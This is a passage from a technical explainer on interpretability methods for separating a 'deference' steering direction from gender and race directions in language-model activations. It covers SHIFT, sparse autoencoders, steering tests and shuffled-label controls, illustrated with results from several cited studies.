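The edit also worked when the résumés had no names and mentioned membership of a college alumni network instead. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The edit removed most of this difference using a race direction derived from names, so the direction must represent more than names.

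It is less certain that the direction represents only race. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige and region, and names carry information about social class, as described earlier. A direction that mixed race with class might reduce both gaps. This may not matter much to an employer who wants equal treatment, but it would matter to a researcher who wanted to remove only race from a deference direction.

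She could use the same method on her transcripts if she had a clean gender direction. The constant b is the same for every text, so it would cancel when she subtracted one average from the other. The result would be the same as projecting the behaviour direction, so it would also lose any real overlap.

### Male professors and female nurses

A well-known test of these repairs uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

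The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and had mostly learned gender. On the balanced set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time but their profession only 61.9% of the time.

Their repair, called SHIFT, relies on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions, called features, are often easier to interpret than the model's individual neurons. One might be active on words about hospitals and another on female pronouns. SHIFT has four steps:

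1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's answers, and keep those with the largest effects. Here there were 67.
2. Have a person look at the ordinary text on which each feature is most active, and at the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero. Marks and colleagues removed 55, such as one that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.
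4. If necessary, train the classifier again on the original texts without those features.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. A perfect repair would bring the gender column to 50%. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
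| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though it used no labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. Having a person choose the features also worked at least as well as using the balanced labels to automatically find the features most responsible for predicting gender. Neurons were a poor substitute for features. Almost none could be interpreted, so Marks and colleagues gave up on having a person choose among them.

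Projection could not have done this using only the male professors and female nurses, because the profession and gender directions computed from them would be identical. SHIFT succeeds because it uses two kinds of outside information. The autoencoder learned its features from general text, where gender and profession are not perfectly linked, and the person knew that being a woman is not part of being a nurse.

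That judgement was fairly easy for nurses and professors but would be harder for deference. A feature for apologising might be part of deference, part of how the model represents women's speech, or both, so researchers could reasonably disagree about removing it. A single feature might also combine the two traits, and then neither keeping nor removing it would be right. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and researchers could not inspect any gender information in that part.

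### Replacing the person

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT so that they could use it to compare autoencoders. Their version ranks each feature by

(d · p)(a₊ − a₋),

where d is the feature's direction, p is the classifier's list of weights, and a₊ and a₋ are the feature's average activations on the two classes. A feature ranks highly if it moves the classifier's score and is more active on one class than the other.

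A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then replaced the human judge. It received the five passages on which a feature was most active and the five words the feature promoted most, and rated how closely the feature was related to each concept. After the researchers adjusted the prompts to improve agreement with human labels, that agreement was 0.58 for profession and 0.44 for gender, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model tended to miss real connections, so it would probably rate some features that carry gender as unrelated to gender.

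They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − original accuracy).

By this measure, the SHIFT result in the table is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, without retraining.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version without a judge, in which they trained a probe for gender and removed the features that mattered most to it. This is much faster, but it needs gender labels, and the labelled texts can't be limited to male professors and female nurses, because on those texts a gender probe and a profession probe would have the same correct answers and so would be the same probe.

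The other expensive step is finding out which features affect the classifier. Methods like the one in SHIFT run each text forwards through the model and then backwards, to estimate what would happen if a feature changed. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid the backward runs with a method called CircuitLasso. It records the features once and fits a regression that predicts the answer from them:

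minimise prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights).

The second term makes most of the weights exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features to inspect. Yin and colleagues tested whether a classifier still works on a different kind of data from its training texts. They report that their method performs comparably to existing methods on this task and uses substantially less computation. They tested it on models with up to 9 billion parameters, far larger than Pythia-70M.

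CircuitLasso produces the list of features with less computation, but someone still has to decide which of them are irrelevant. The regression can also leave out a feature that carries gender because another feature already predicts the same answers. If the researcher removes the listed feature and retrains the classifier, it may start to use the omitted one, so she would need to repeat the search after retraining.

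### Cleaning a steering vector without gender labels

A researcher who has neither gender labels nor a clean gender direction can still look at how speakers vary within each side, provided the transcripts include some deferential men and assertive women. In the 80/20 transcripts without noise, deferential speakers differ from one another only in gender, and so do assertive speakers. The direction of greatest variation within both sides is therefore (0, 1). Removing it from (2, 1.8) gives (2, 0) without using any gender labels.

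Real transcripts also vary in topic, length and style, so gender may not stand out. Some of the shared variation may be part of the behaviour itself. People defer or assert themselves to different degrees, so a method that suppresses everything that varies within both sides could suppress degrees of deference too. Linear discriminant analysis is less risky because it reduces the weight of such directions without removing them, but it left an error of about 20° in the earlier example. If all the deferential speakers are women and all the assertive ones are men, gender doesn't vary within either side, and this approach leaves the direction at (2, 3).

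The researcher can also clean the vector with a sparse autoencoder, by expressing the difference in means as a sum of features and leaving out those that represent gender. She should compute the features for each text before averaging and subtracting, because autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations, and a difference between two averages doesn't resemble an activation. This works even when gender and behaviour coincide perfectly, but she has to judge each feature, as with SHIFT.

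### Combinations that nobody observed

The methods differ in what the researcher has to know about the unwanted trait:

| Method | What she needs |
|---|---|
| Projection | An identity direction from texts in which identity and behaviour are independent |
| LEACE and iterative nullspace projection | Identity labels for texts of that kind |
| Affine editing | An identity direction from such texts, and the average score of each group |
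| SHIFT | Features that separate the traits, and a judge who can recognise the irrelevant ones |
| Suppressing shared variation | Some texts that go against the association, with or without labels |

None of this knowledge is enough to calculate an interaction if a combination of the traits is missing. Suppose a dataset contains only deferential women, whose average is (3, 3), and assertive men, whose average is (0, 0). The researcher has a perfect gender direction, (0, 3), from assertive speakers in other texts. Subtracting it from the difference between the two averages leaves (3, 0), the correct effect of deferring among women. The effect among men, which is also needed to calculate the interaction, remains unknown.

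The average for deferential men could still be anything. If it is (3, 0), there is no interaction. If it is (2, 0), deferring has a weaker effect on men. If it is (0, 2), deferring changes men's activations in a completely different direction. The dataset and the gender direction are the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to work out which case is true. The main effect of deferring is also unknown, because it is the average of the effects in women and men. A researcher who steers male characters with (3, 0) is assuming that the interaction is zero.

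SHIFT has the same limitation. It performed well on male nurses and female professors, but Marks and colleagues knew this only because their balanced test set contained both. Without that test set, nobody would have noticed that accuracy in the worst group was 12.5 percentage points below the average before retraining.

Even a few texts from the missing cells are therefore very useful. They won't be enough to estimate the whole interaction vector, but the researcher can use them to measure the interaction along one direction chosen in advance. With the cell sizes in the earlier table, the standard error of this measurement is about 0.65 if each rare cell has five texts and 0.35 if each has 20. An interaction of 1 would be hard to distinguish from noise with five texts per cell, but nearly three standard errors from zero with 20.

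## How is a separated direction tested?

The researcher computes the behaviour direction B and the identity direction I from 40 of her 50 scenarios and keeps the other 10 for testing. In three of her tests, she only reads activations, to check whether scores along B vary with deference but not with gender. In the fourth, she adds the directions to the model and measures what changes.

### Learning from women and testing on men

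She first computes a deference direction from the women's texts alone, m11 − m01, and uses it to score men in the ten new scenarios. The scenarios have to be new because women and men give the same replies, so in the old scenarios a direction that captured only the wording of the women's replies would also separate the men's. She also scores women in the new scenarios, since any direction may do worse on unfamiliar texts, and then repeats the procedure with the genders swapped. A direction passes if it separates deferential from assertive speakers about as well in the other gender as in the one it was computed from.

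A direction found in women can fail on men in a mild way or a serious one. Suppose the vector for being a woman is (1, 3), as in an earlier example, and deferring adds (2, 0) for everyone. Along the women's direction, (2, 0), assertive women score 2 and deferential women score 6, so the researcher sets the cut-off at 4. Assertive men score 0 and deferential men score exactly 4, so with some noise the test misses about half of the deferential men. This failure is mild because the direction still ranks deferential men above assertive men, and a new cut-off fixes it. The failure is serious when the ranking itself is lost. If deferring shifts women by (0, 2) and men by (2, 0), the women's direction gives deferential and assertive men the same score, and there is no common direction. The researcher should therefore report both accuracy and ranking.

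A contaminated direction can pass this test. The direction from the uncrossed 80/20 transcripts, (2, 1.8), gives assertive men a score of 0, deferential men 4, assertive women 5.4 and deferential women 9.4. It correctly ranks deferential people above assertive people within each gender, even though gender accounts for 5.4 of the 9.4 points between an assertive man and a deferential woman.

### Comparing women and men who behave alike

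To find that contamination, she compares women's and men's scores among deferential speakers, and again among assertive ones. The direction passes if women and men score about the same within each group.

| Direction | Gap between deferential and assertive speakers | Gap between women and men who behave alike |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed, (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Uncrossed, (2, 1.8) | 4 | 5.4 |
| Crossed, in a model that treats deference as a sign of being a woman, (2, 0.6) | 4.36 | 1.8 |

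The last row is the case from an earlier section that crossing can't fix and the interaction can't reveal. It passes the transfer test but fails this one.

Holding behaviour constant matters whenever the cells are unequal. In the 80/20 transcripts, women score higher than men on average even along (2, 0), because more women defer.

With real activations the gap will never be exactly zero. She can compute it for each scenario, check whether the average differs from zero by more than the spread would explain, and compare its size with the gap for behaviour. A gap doesn't necessarily mean she made a mistake, since women score higher even on a perfectly measured B if the two vectors overlap, as they do when being a woman is (1, 3).

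Passing also doesn't mean that the activations contain no information about gender. The test only covers the score along B, and a new probe trained on the whole activation would probably detect gender easily.

### New scenarios and new templates

Every template has so far appeared in both the training and the test texts, so the direction might depend on the format of emails or novels. To check, she leaves one template at a time out of the training texts. She computes B from the 480 texts that combine 40 scenarios with three templates, then scores the 40 texts that combine the ten new scenarios with the fourth template. If B works on the other three templates but fails on emails, it tracks deference only in some kinds of text.

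The researcher also has to choose the layer, and anything else she selects by looking at results, without using the test texts. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Robbani studied 169 groups that each combine two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, and compared the distances between the groups' activations with the differences between their answers to Pew opinion surveys. He made this comparison at 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B, mostly attention heads, which are the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer.

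For groups defined by race and religion, the best head's distances had a correlation of 0.45 with the survey differences. When Robbani chose the head using one part of the data and scored it on another, the correlation fell to between 0.21 and 0.32. For age and political party, it fell less, from 0.74 to about 0.6. The best of 1,024 heads can have a high correlation by chance alone. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best head's correlation exceeded a cutoff in one shuffle out of twenty, and that cutoff ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 depending on the type of group.

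Templates can differ more than emails and meeting transcripts do. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed three vectors for an evil persona in the base model OLMo-3 7B, from descriptions of a character, from dialogues and from short stories. They then steered with each vector in all three kinds of text. The table gives the average rise in a judge model's score for evil, from 0 to 100:

| Vector learned from | Descriptions | Dialogues | Stories |
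|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

All the effects were statistically significant except the dialogue vector's effect on stories. The kind of text a vector was tested on made more difference than the kind it was learned from, so a weak result on a new template may only mean that the template is hard to steer. Comparing the result with that of a vector learned from the same template helps to show whether the template or the vector is responsible. The dialogue vector's effect on stories was about two thirds of the story vector's.

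### Steering with both directions

For the steering test, the researcher takes new scenarios that don't mention the engineer's gender and lets the model write the engineer's reply. A judge scores the reply for deference. She then measures gender separately, for example by how probable the model finds "she" rather than "he" in a following sentence about the engineer. She does this once with B added and once with I added, which gives four effects. In the running example, the shifts in the activations would be as follows, where 100% is the full distance between the two groups:

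| Direction added | Towards deferential | Towards woman |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed behaviour, (2, 0) | 100% | 0% |
| Crossed identity, (0, 3) | 0% | 100% |
| Uncrossed behaviour, (2, 1.8) | 100% | 60% |
| Uncrossed identity, (1.2, 3) | 60% | 100% |

Measuring only deference would miss the problem in the third row, because the crossed and uncrossed directions make the model equally deferential. The model's outputs won't match these percentages exactly, since later layers can amplify a shift or have no response to it.

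Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, report effects of this kind for personality. Using the persona vectors procedure, they extracted ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions. A judge model scored the steered responses from 0 to 100, and in a check on 200 responses its ratings correlated at about 0.91 with those of three human experts. Adding the vectors for inventive and nervous gave these scores:

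| Vector added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The first two columns are close to the ideal. Each vector raised its own trait by 25 to 33 points and changed the other by 0.2. The third column shows why the choice of outcomes matters, because the nervous vector also made the model more careless, by 7.7 points here and by 15.4 at twice the strength. Its cosine similarity with the careless vector was 0.60, whereas Feng and colleagues had picked inventive and nervous for this experiment partly because their vectors were nearly perpendicular. Other pairs overlapped even more. Calm and dependable, for example, had a similarity of 0.75, so a table of four effects for that pair might look much worse.

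A second experiment varied the strength of the compassionate vector from −1 to 2 while keeping the outgoing vector at 1. At layer 20, the compassion score rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while the outgoing score rose from 84.2 to 86.1. Results at the four neighbouring layers were similar. The outgoing score never differed by more than 1.2 points from its value without the compassionate vector.

The experiment by Feng and colleagues cannot establish their conclusion that the vectors are causally independent. They varied only one of the two vectors, so they did not measure how the outgoing vector affects compassion at different strengths. Compassion also started at 91.0, which left little room for it to rise.

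Their own figures also suggest an interaction. Subtracting the compassionate vector alone lowered compassion from 90.8 to 71.8, but subtracting it with the outgoing vector also applied lowered compassion only from 91.0 to 85.3. If the two sets of scores are comparable, steering the model to be outgoing partly protected its compassion, and the two effects don't simply add. Testing a full grid of strengths for both vectors would settle this.

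A researcher should also measure outcomes that have no obvious connection with either trait. Without steering, the model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark. The inventive vector raised this to 29.8%, and the nervous vector lowered it to 21.1%. A researcher who measured only inventiveness and nervousness would have concluded that the vectors had no side effects.

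### Five agent traits with one main effect

The results can be very different when the traits concern how a model uses tools. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, studied five traits, including deference, in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. Yap trained a linear probe for each trait on the features of a sparse autoencoder, then converted the probe's weights into a vector in the residual stream. The model worked through 50 scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question.

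The table gives each vector's effect on five measures, in standard deviations:

| Vector | Deference | Autonomy | Risk-taking | Tool use | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Autonomy | −0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Risk-taking | −1.29 | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.26 | −0.49 |
| Tool use | −0.68 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Persistence | −1.29 | 1.29 | 0.47 | 0.25 | −0.52 |

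None of the five vectors had its largest effect on its own trait, and the deference vector made the model less deferential. Yap concludes that they all act mainly on one axis, from asking the user to acting independently. Yet the vectors were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine similarity above 0.09. Several came from different layers, which makes those angles hard to interpret, but the case again illustrates that perpendicularity is weak evidence of separate effects.

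The measures exaggerate the overlap. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything and as deferential if it asked at least once, so one score must fall when the other rises. Runs in which the model called no tools also counted as autonomous, and these made up 38% of scenarios without steering and 70% under the best setting Yap reports for the risk-taking vector. The value of 1.29 for that vector may therefore reflect a model that had stopped working properly. Yap points out that tool use and risk-taking come from separate counts and also rose, which is better evidence for a common axis. But those rises were clearest for the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors.

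The vectors also differed more than the table suggests. With the autonomy vector, 48% of the model's tool calls ran code and 44% searched the web. With the tool-use vector at a higher strength, 88% searched the web.

The deference effect may have reversed because the training prompts and the test defined deference differently. Yap's training prompts were about following instructions literally, avoiding challenges and holding back suggestions, but the test measured how often the model asked the user for input. An assistant that follows instructions literally may well ask fewer questions. A researcher with the transcripts about launch dates faces the same risk if she defines deference as giving way in a disagreement but tests it by counting apologies.

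### Random directions and shuffled labels

A large enough push in any direction can change a model's behaviour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their persona vectors with two kinds of control, both added at the same layer and strength as the real vector:

1. **A random direction.** They drew every entry of the vector at random. This shows what a push of that size does by itself.
2. **Shuffled labels.** They took the responses behind the real vector, swapped the label of each one with a probability of one half, and computed the difference in means again. This shows what a vector from the same activations does when the labels carry no information about the trait.

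One experiment tested four traits at five points in OLMo-3's pretraining, with three random versions of each control. The real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large as those of the controls. For sycophancy, the controls lowered the score in eight of ten cases, while the real vector raised it by as much as 42.5 points. The appropriate baseline for a steering effect is therefore the controls' effect, which may not be zero.

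With only three random versions as controls, a vector that was no better than them would still beat all three a quarter of the time. With 19 controls, it would do so one time in twenty. Luck is still an unlikely explanation here, because the gap is large and repeats across traits and checkpoints. In Yap's study, each of the 35 steering conditions used one of the five trait vectors, so we don't know whether a random vector of the same length would also have stopped the model from asking questions.

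Neither control can detect whether a direction also encodes a correlated identity. In the 80/20 transcripts, shuffling all the labels removes their link with gender as well as their link with deference. The uncrossed direction would easily outperform both controls, partly because it also encodes gender.

The researcher can instead shuffle the deference labels separately among the women and among the men, so that 80 of the women and 20 of the men still count as deferential. Within each gender, the labels are then unrelated to behaviour, but they are as closely linked to gender as before. On average the resulting vector is (0.72, 1.8), which is 0.6 times the difference between the women's and men's averages. If steering with this vector makes characters more female, the labels' association with gender is enough to cause that effect. In a crossed dataset with equal cells, the same shuffle produces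 a vector that is only noise.

### When a model does not use what a probe can read

A probe can accurately read a trait from activations that the model doesn't use to choose its answer. Only changing the activations can show whether they affect the answer. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested this with the realization effect, which is the finding that people who gamble or invest tend to take more risks after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, and fewer once they have settled the loss.

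Walsh and Barkett used 756 matched pairs of prompts, each pairing a settled outcome with an open one, and took the difference in mean activations between the two kinds at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The resulting direction separated settled from open outcomes in new prompts, including 40 pairs written by a different model. They then added the direction while Gemma answered 648 prompts that asked for a wager of up to 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk from 1 to 5.

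The median change in both answers was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 francs after a push towards "settled" at a strength of 50, and by 12 francs after an equally strong push the other way. If the direction controlled the wager, one push should have raised it and the other lowered it. About a quarter of the prompts were excluded from each comparison because they lacked a usable pair of answers, so these averages are not very reliable, but they give no sign that the direction controls the wager.

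In the unsteered answers, wagers were 84 francs larger when the prompt scored one standard deviation higher along the direction. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for the topic, the amount of money and other features of the prompts, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Similarly, if a deference score predicted how often a model apologised only because both varied with the scenario, controlling for the scenario would shrink the correlation.

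Their result has at least three possible explanations. Gemma may represent whether an outcome is settled but not use this when choosing a wager. It may use the information, but in a form that this direction doesn't capture. Or the intervention may have been too weak or in the wrong place. They investigated the last possibility by steering Gemma with a closely related vector while it classified outcomes as settled or open. The share it classified as settled rose from 14.0% to 19.8% when they steered towards "settled" and fell to 12.0% when they steered the other way. The vector therefore had very little influence, even on a direct question about the trait. Some prompts in this check contained the instruction twice, so Walsh and Barkett treat the check only as a diagnostic.

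A vector's effect can depend on which tokens it is added to. Yap's autonomy vector raised the number of tool calls that acted on the task by about one standard deviation when added at every token, but had no detectable effect when added only while the model was writing its response. Walsh and Barkett added their vector at the last token at each step, so adding it throughout the prompt might have had a larger effect.

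Yap provides a second comparison between reading and steering. The probes for risk-taking and tool use came from the same layer and predicted their traits about equally well, explaining 79.5% and 79.2% of the variation. However, only steering with the tool-use vector made the model act more often instead of asking. Steering with the risk-taking vector reduced the model's questions to the user and left many runs without any tool calls, so Yap goes too far in calling that direction causally inert, but it did not produce the behaviour it was meant to represent. The accuracy of the probes did not predict this difference between the vectors.

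### A map of social groups that hardly affects the answers

Robbani's study of demographic groups applies the same distinction to identity. One attention head in layer 11 of Mistral-7B arranged the groups in roughly the way their survey answers did, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.67 across all six types of group. Part of this match came from the wording of the labels, since "some college" is closer in wording to "college graduate" than to other labels. After Robbani controlled for similarity in wording, the correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.35, although most of the others fell less.

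Before changing any activations, Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt to see how much the model's answers depended on it. This moved the predicted answers only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real ones, when the typical prediction error was 0.37. If changing the text itself has so little effect, we shouldn't expect changing one part of the activations to do much. The researcher studying deference should measure this limit too. If replacing "a woman" with "a man" barely changes what her model writes, a failure to steer with I is weak evidence about the quality of I.

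Robbani then copied activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, for all 32 heads of a layer at once. The effect was clearest for race combined with political ideology, where the head's map was among the poorest. The effect for age combined with party, which had one of the best maps, was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Robbani concludes that having a faithful map and using it are separate properties.

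The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Copying layer 11 produced 42% of the largest possible shift for race and ideology and 41% for age and party. The two effects were about the same size on average and differed mainly in how consistent they were across the 12 pairs of groups in each test. Robbani also ran these interventions on only one model and changed one layer at a time, so the model could have relied on copies of the information elsewhere.

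For race and religion, copying only the head with the good map moved the predictions away from the target group's real answers, and did worse than copying random heads in all 12 pairs. Choosing where to steer by how well a location can be read would therefore have made the predictions worse.

Even the probe readings contained less information about identity than they seemed to. A probe on that head predicted the groups' survey answers 21% to 31% more accurately than the model's own answers did, but a baseline that did not use the group, and averaged other groups' real answers to the same question, was more accurate still. For age and party, the baseline's error was 0.133, compared with 0.211 for a probe and 0.300 for the model. The probes had mostly learned which answers were popular and captured little about which groups favoured them. A probe for deference could likewise do well by detecting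 scenarios in which most people give way, so each scenario in the crossed dataset contains both kinds of reply.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Braun's vectors from seven prompt formats, described earlier, pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. A short calculation explains how this can happen. Suppose that adding a small vector v changes the measured outcomes by Jv, where J is a matrix with one row for each outcome and one column for each entry of the activation. If some other vector w has no effect on those outcomes, so that Jw = 0, then

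J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv.

Adding v + w therefore has exactly the same measured effect as adding v. In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, a researcher who measures deference and gender has two rows, so vectors like w span at least 4,094 dimensions. Measuring both outcomes separately in 50 scenarios gives 100 rows, and vectors like w still span at least 3,996 dimensions. The vectors v and v + w can also point in very different directions. If v is (2, 0, 0) and w is (0, 0, 5), the cosine similarity between v and v + w is 0.37.

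The argument assumes that the push is small enough for its effects to simply add up, since a large w could disrupt later layers and make the text incoherent. It also assumes that the researcher measured only a limited set of outcomes on a limited set of prompts. More varied measurements add rows to J and rule out more vectors, so two directions that look equivalent in one test may differ in another.

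Moskvoretskii and colleagues' three vectors for evil had similar average effects, between 9.9 and 12.8 points, although their cosine similarities with one another were all below 0.5. Vectors from very early in pretraining had cosine similarities of only around 0.3 with the final ones, and many of them still steered the finished model. But when the researchers sorted the steered responses by the kind of evil they expressed, the mix differed between vectors. The vector from descriptions produced more retaliation for wounded pride, and the one from dialogues produced more harm in the name of a moral cause.

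Reading tests can distinguish some vectors that steering tests can't. Suppose the third entry in the example above represents the topic of the conversation and has no influence on deference or gender. Steering with v + w would then give a perfect table of four effects, but as a detector v + w would score conversations on some topics as more deferential than others, which the comparison across new scenarios would reveal. Trying many vectors and keeping whichever steers best would not rule out such a component, so it is safer to compute B from the cell averages and use steering only to check it.
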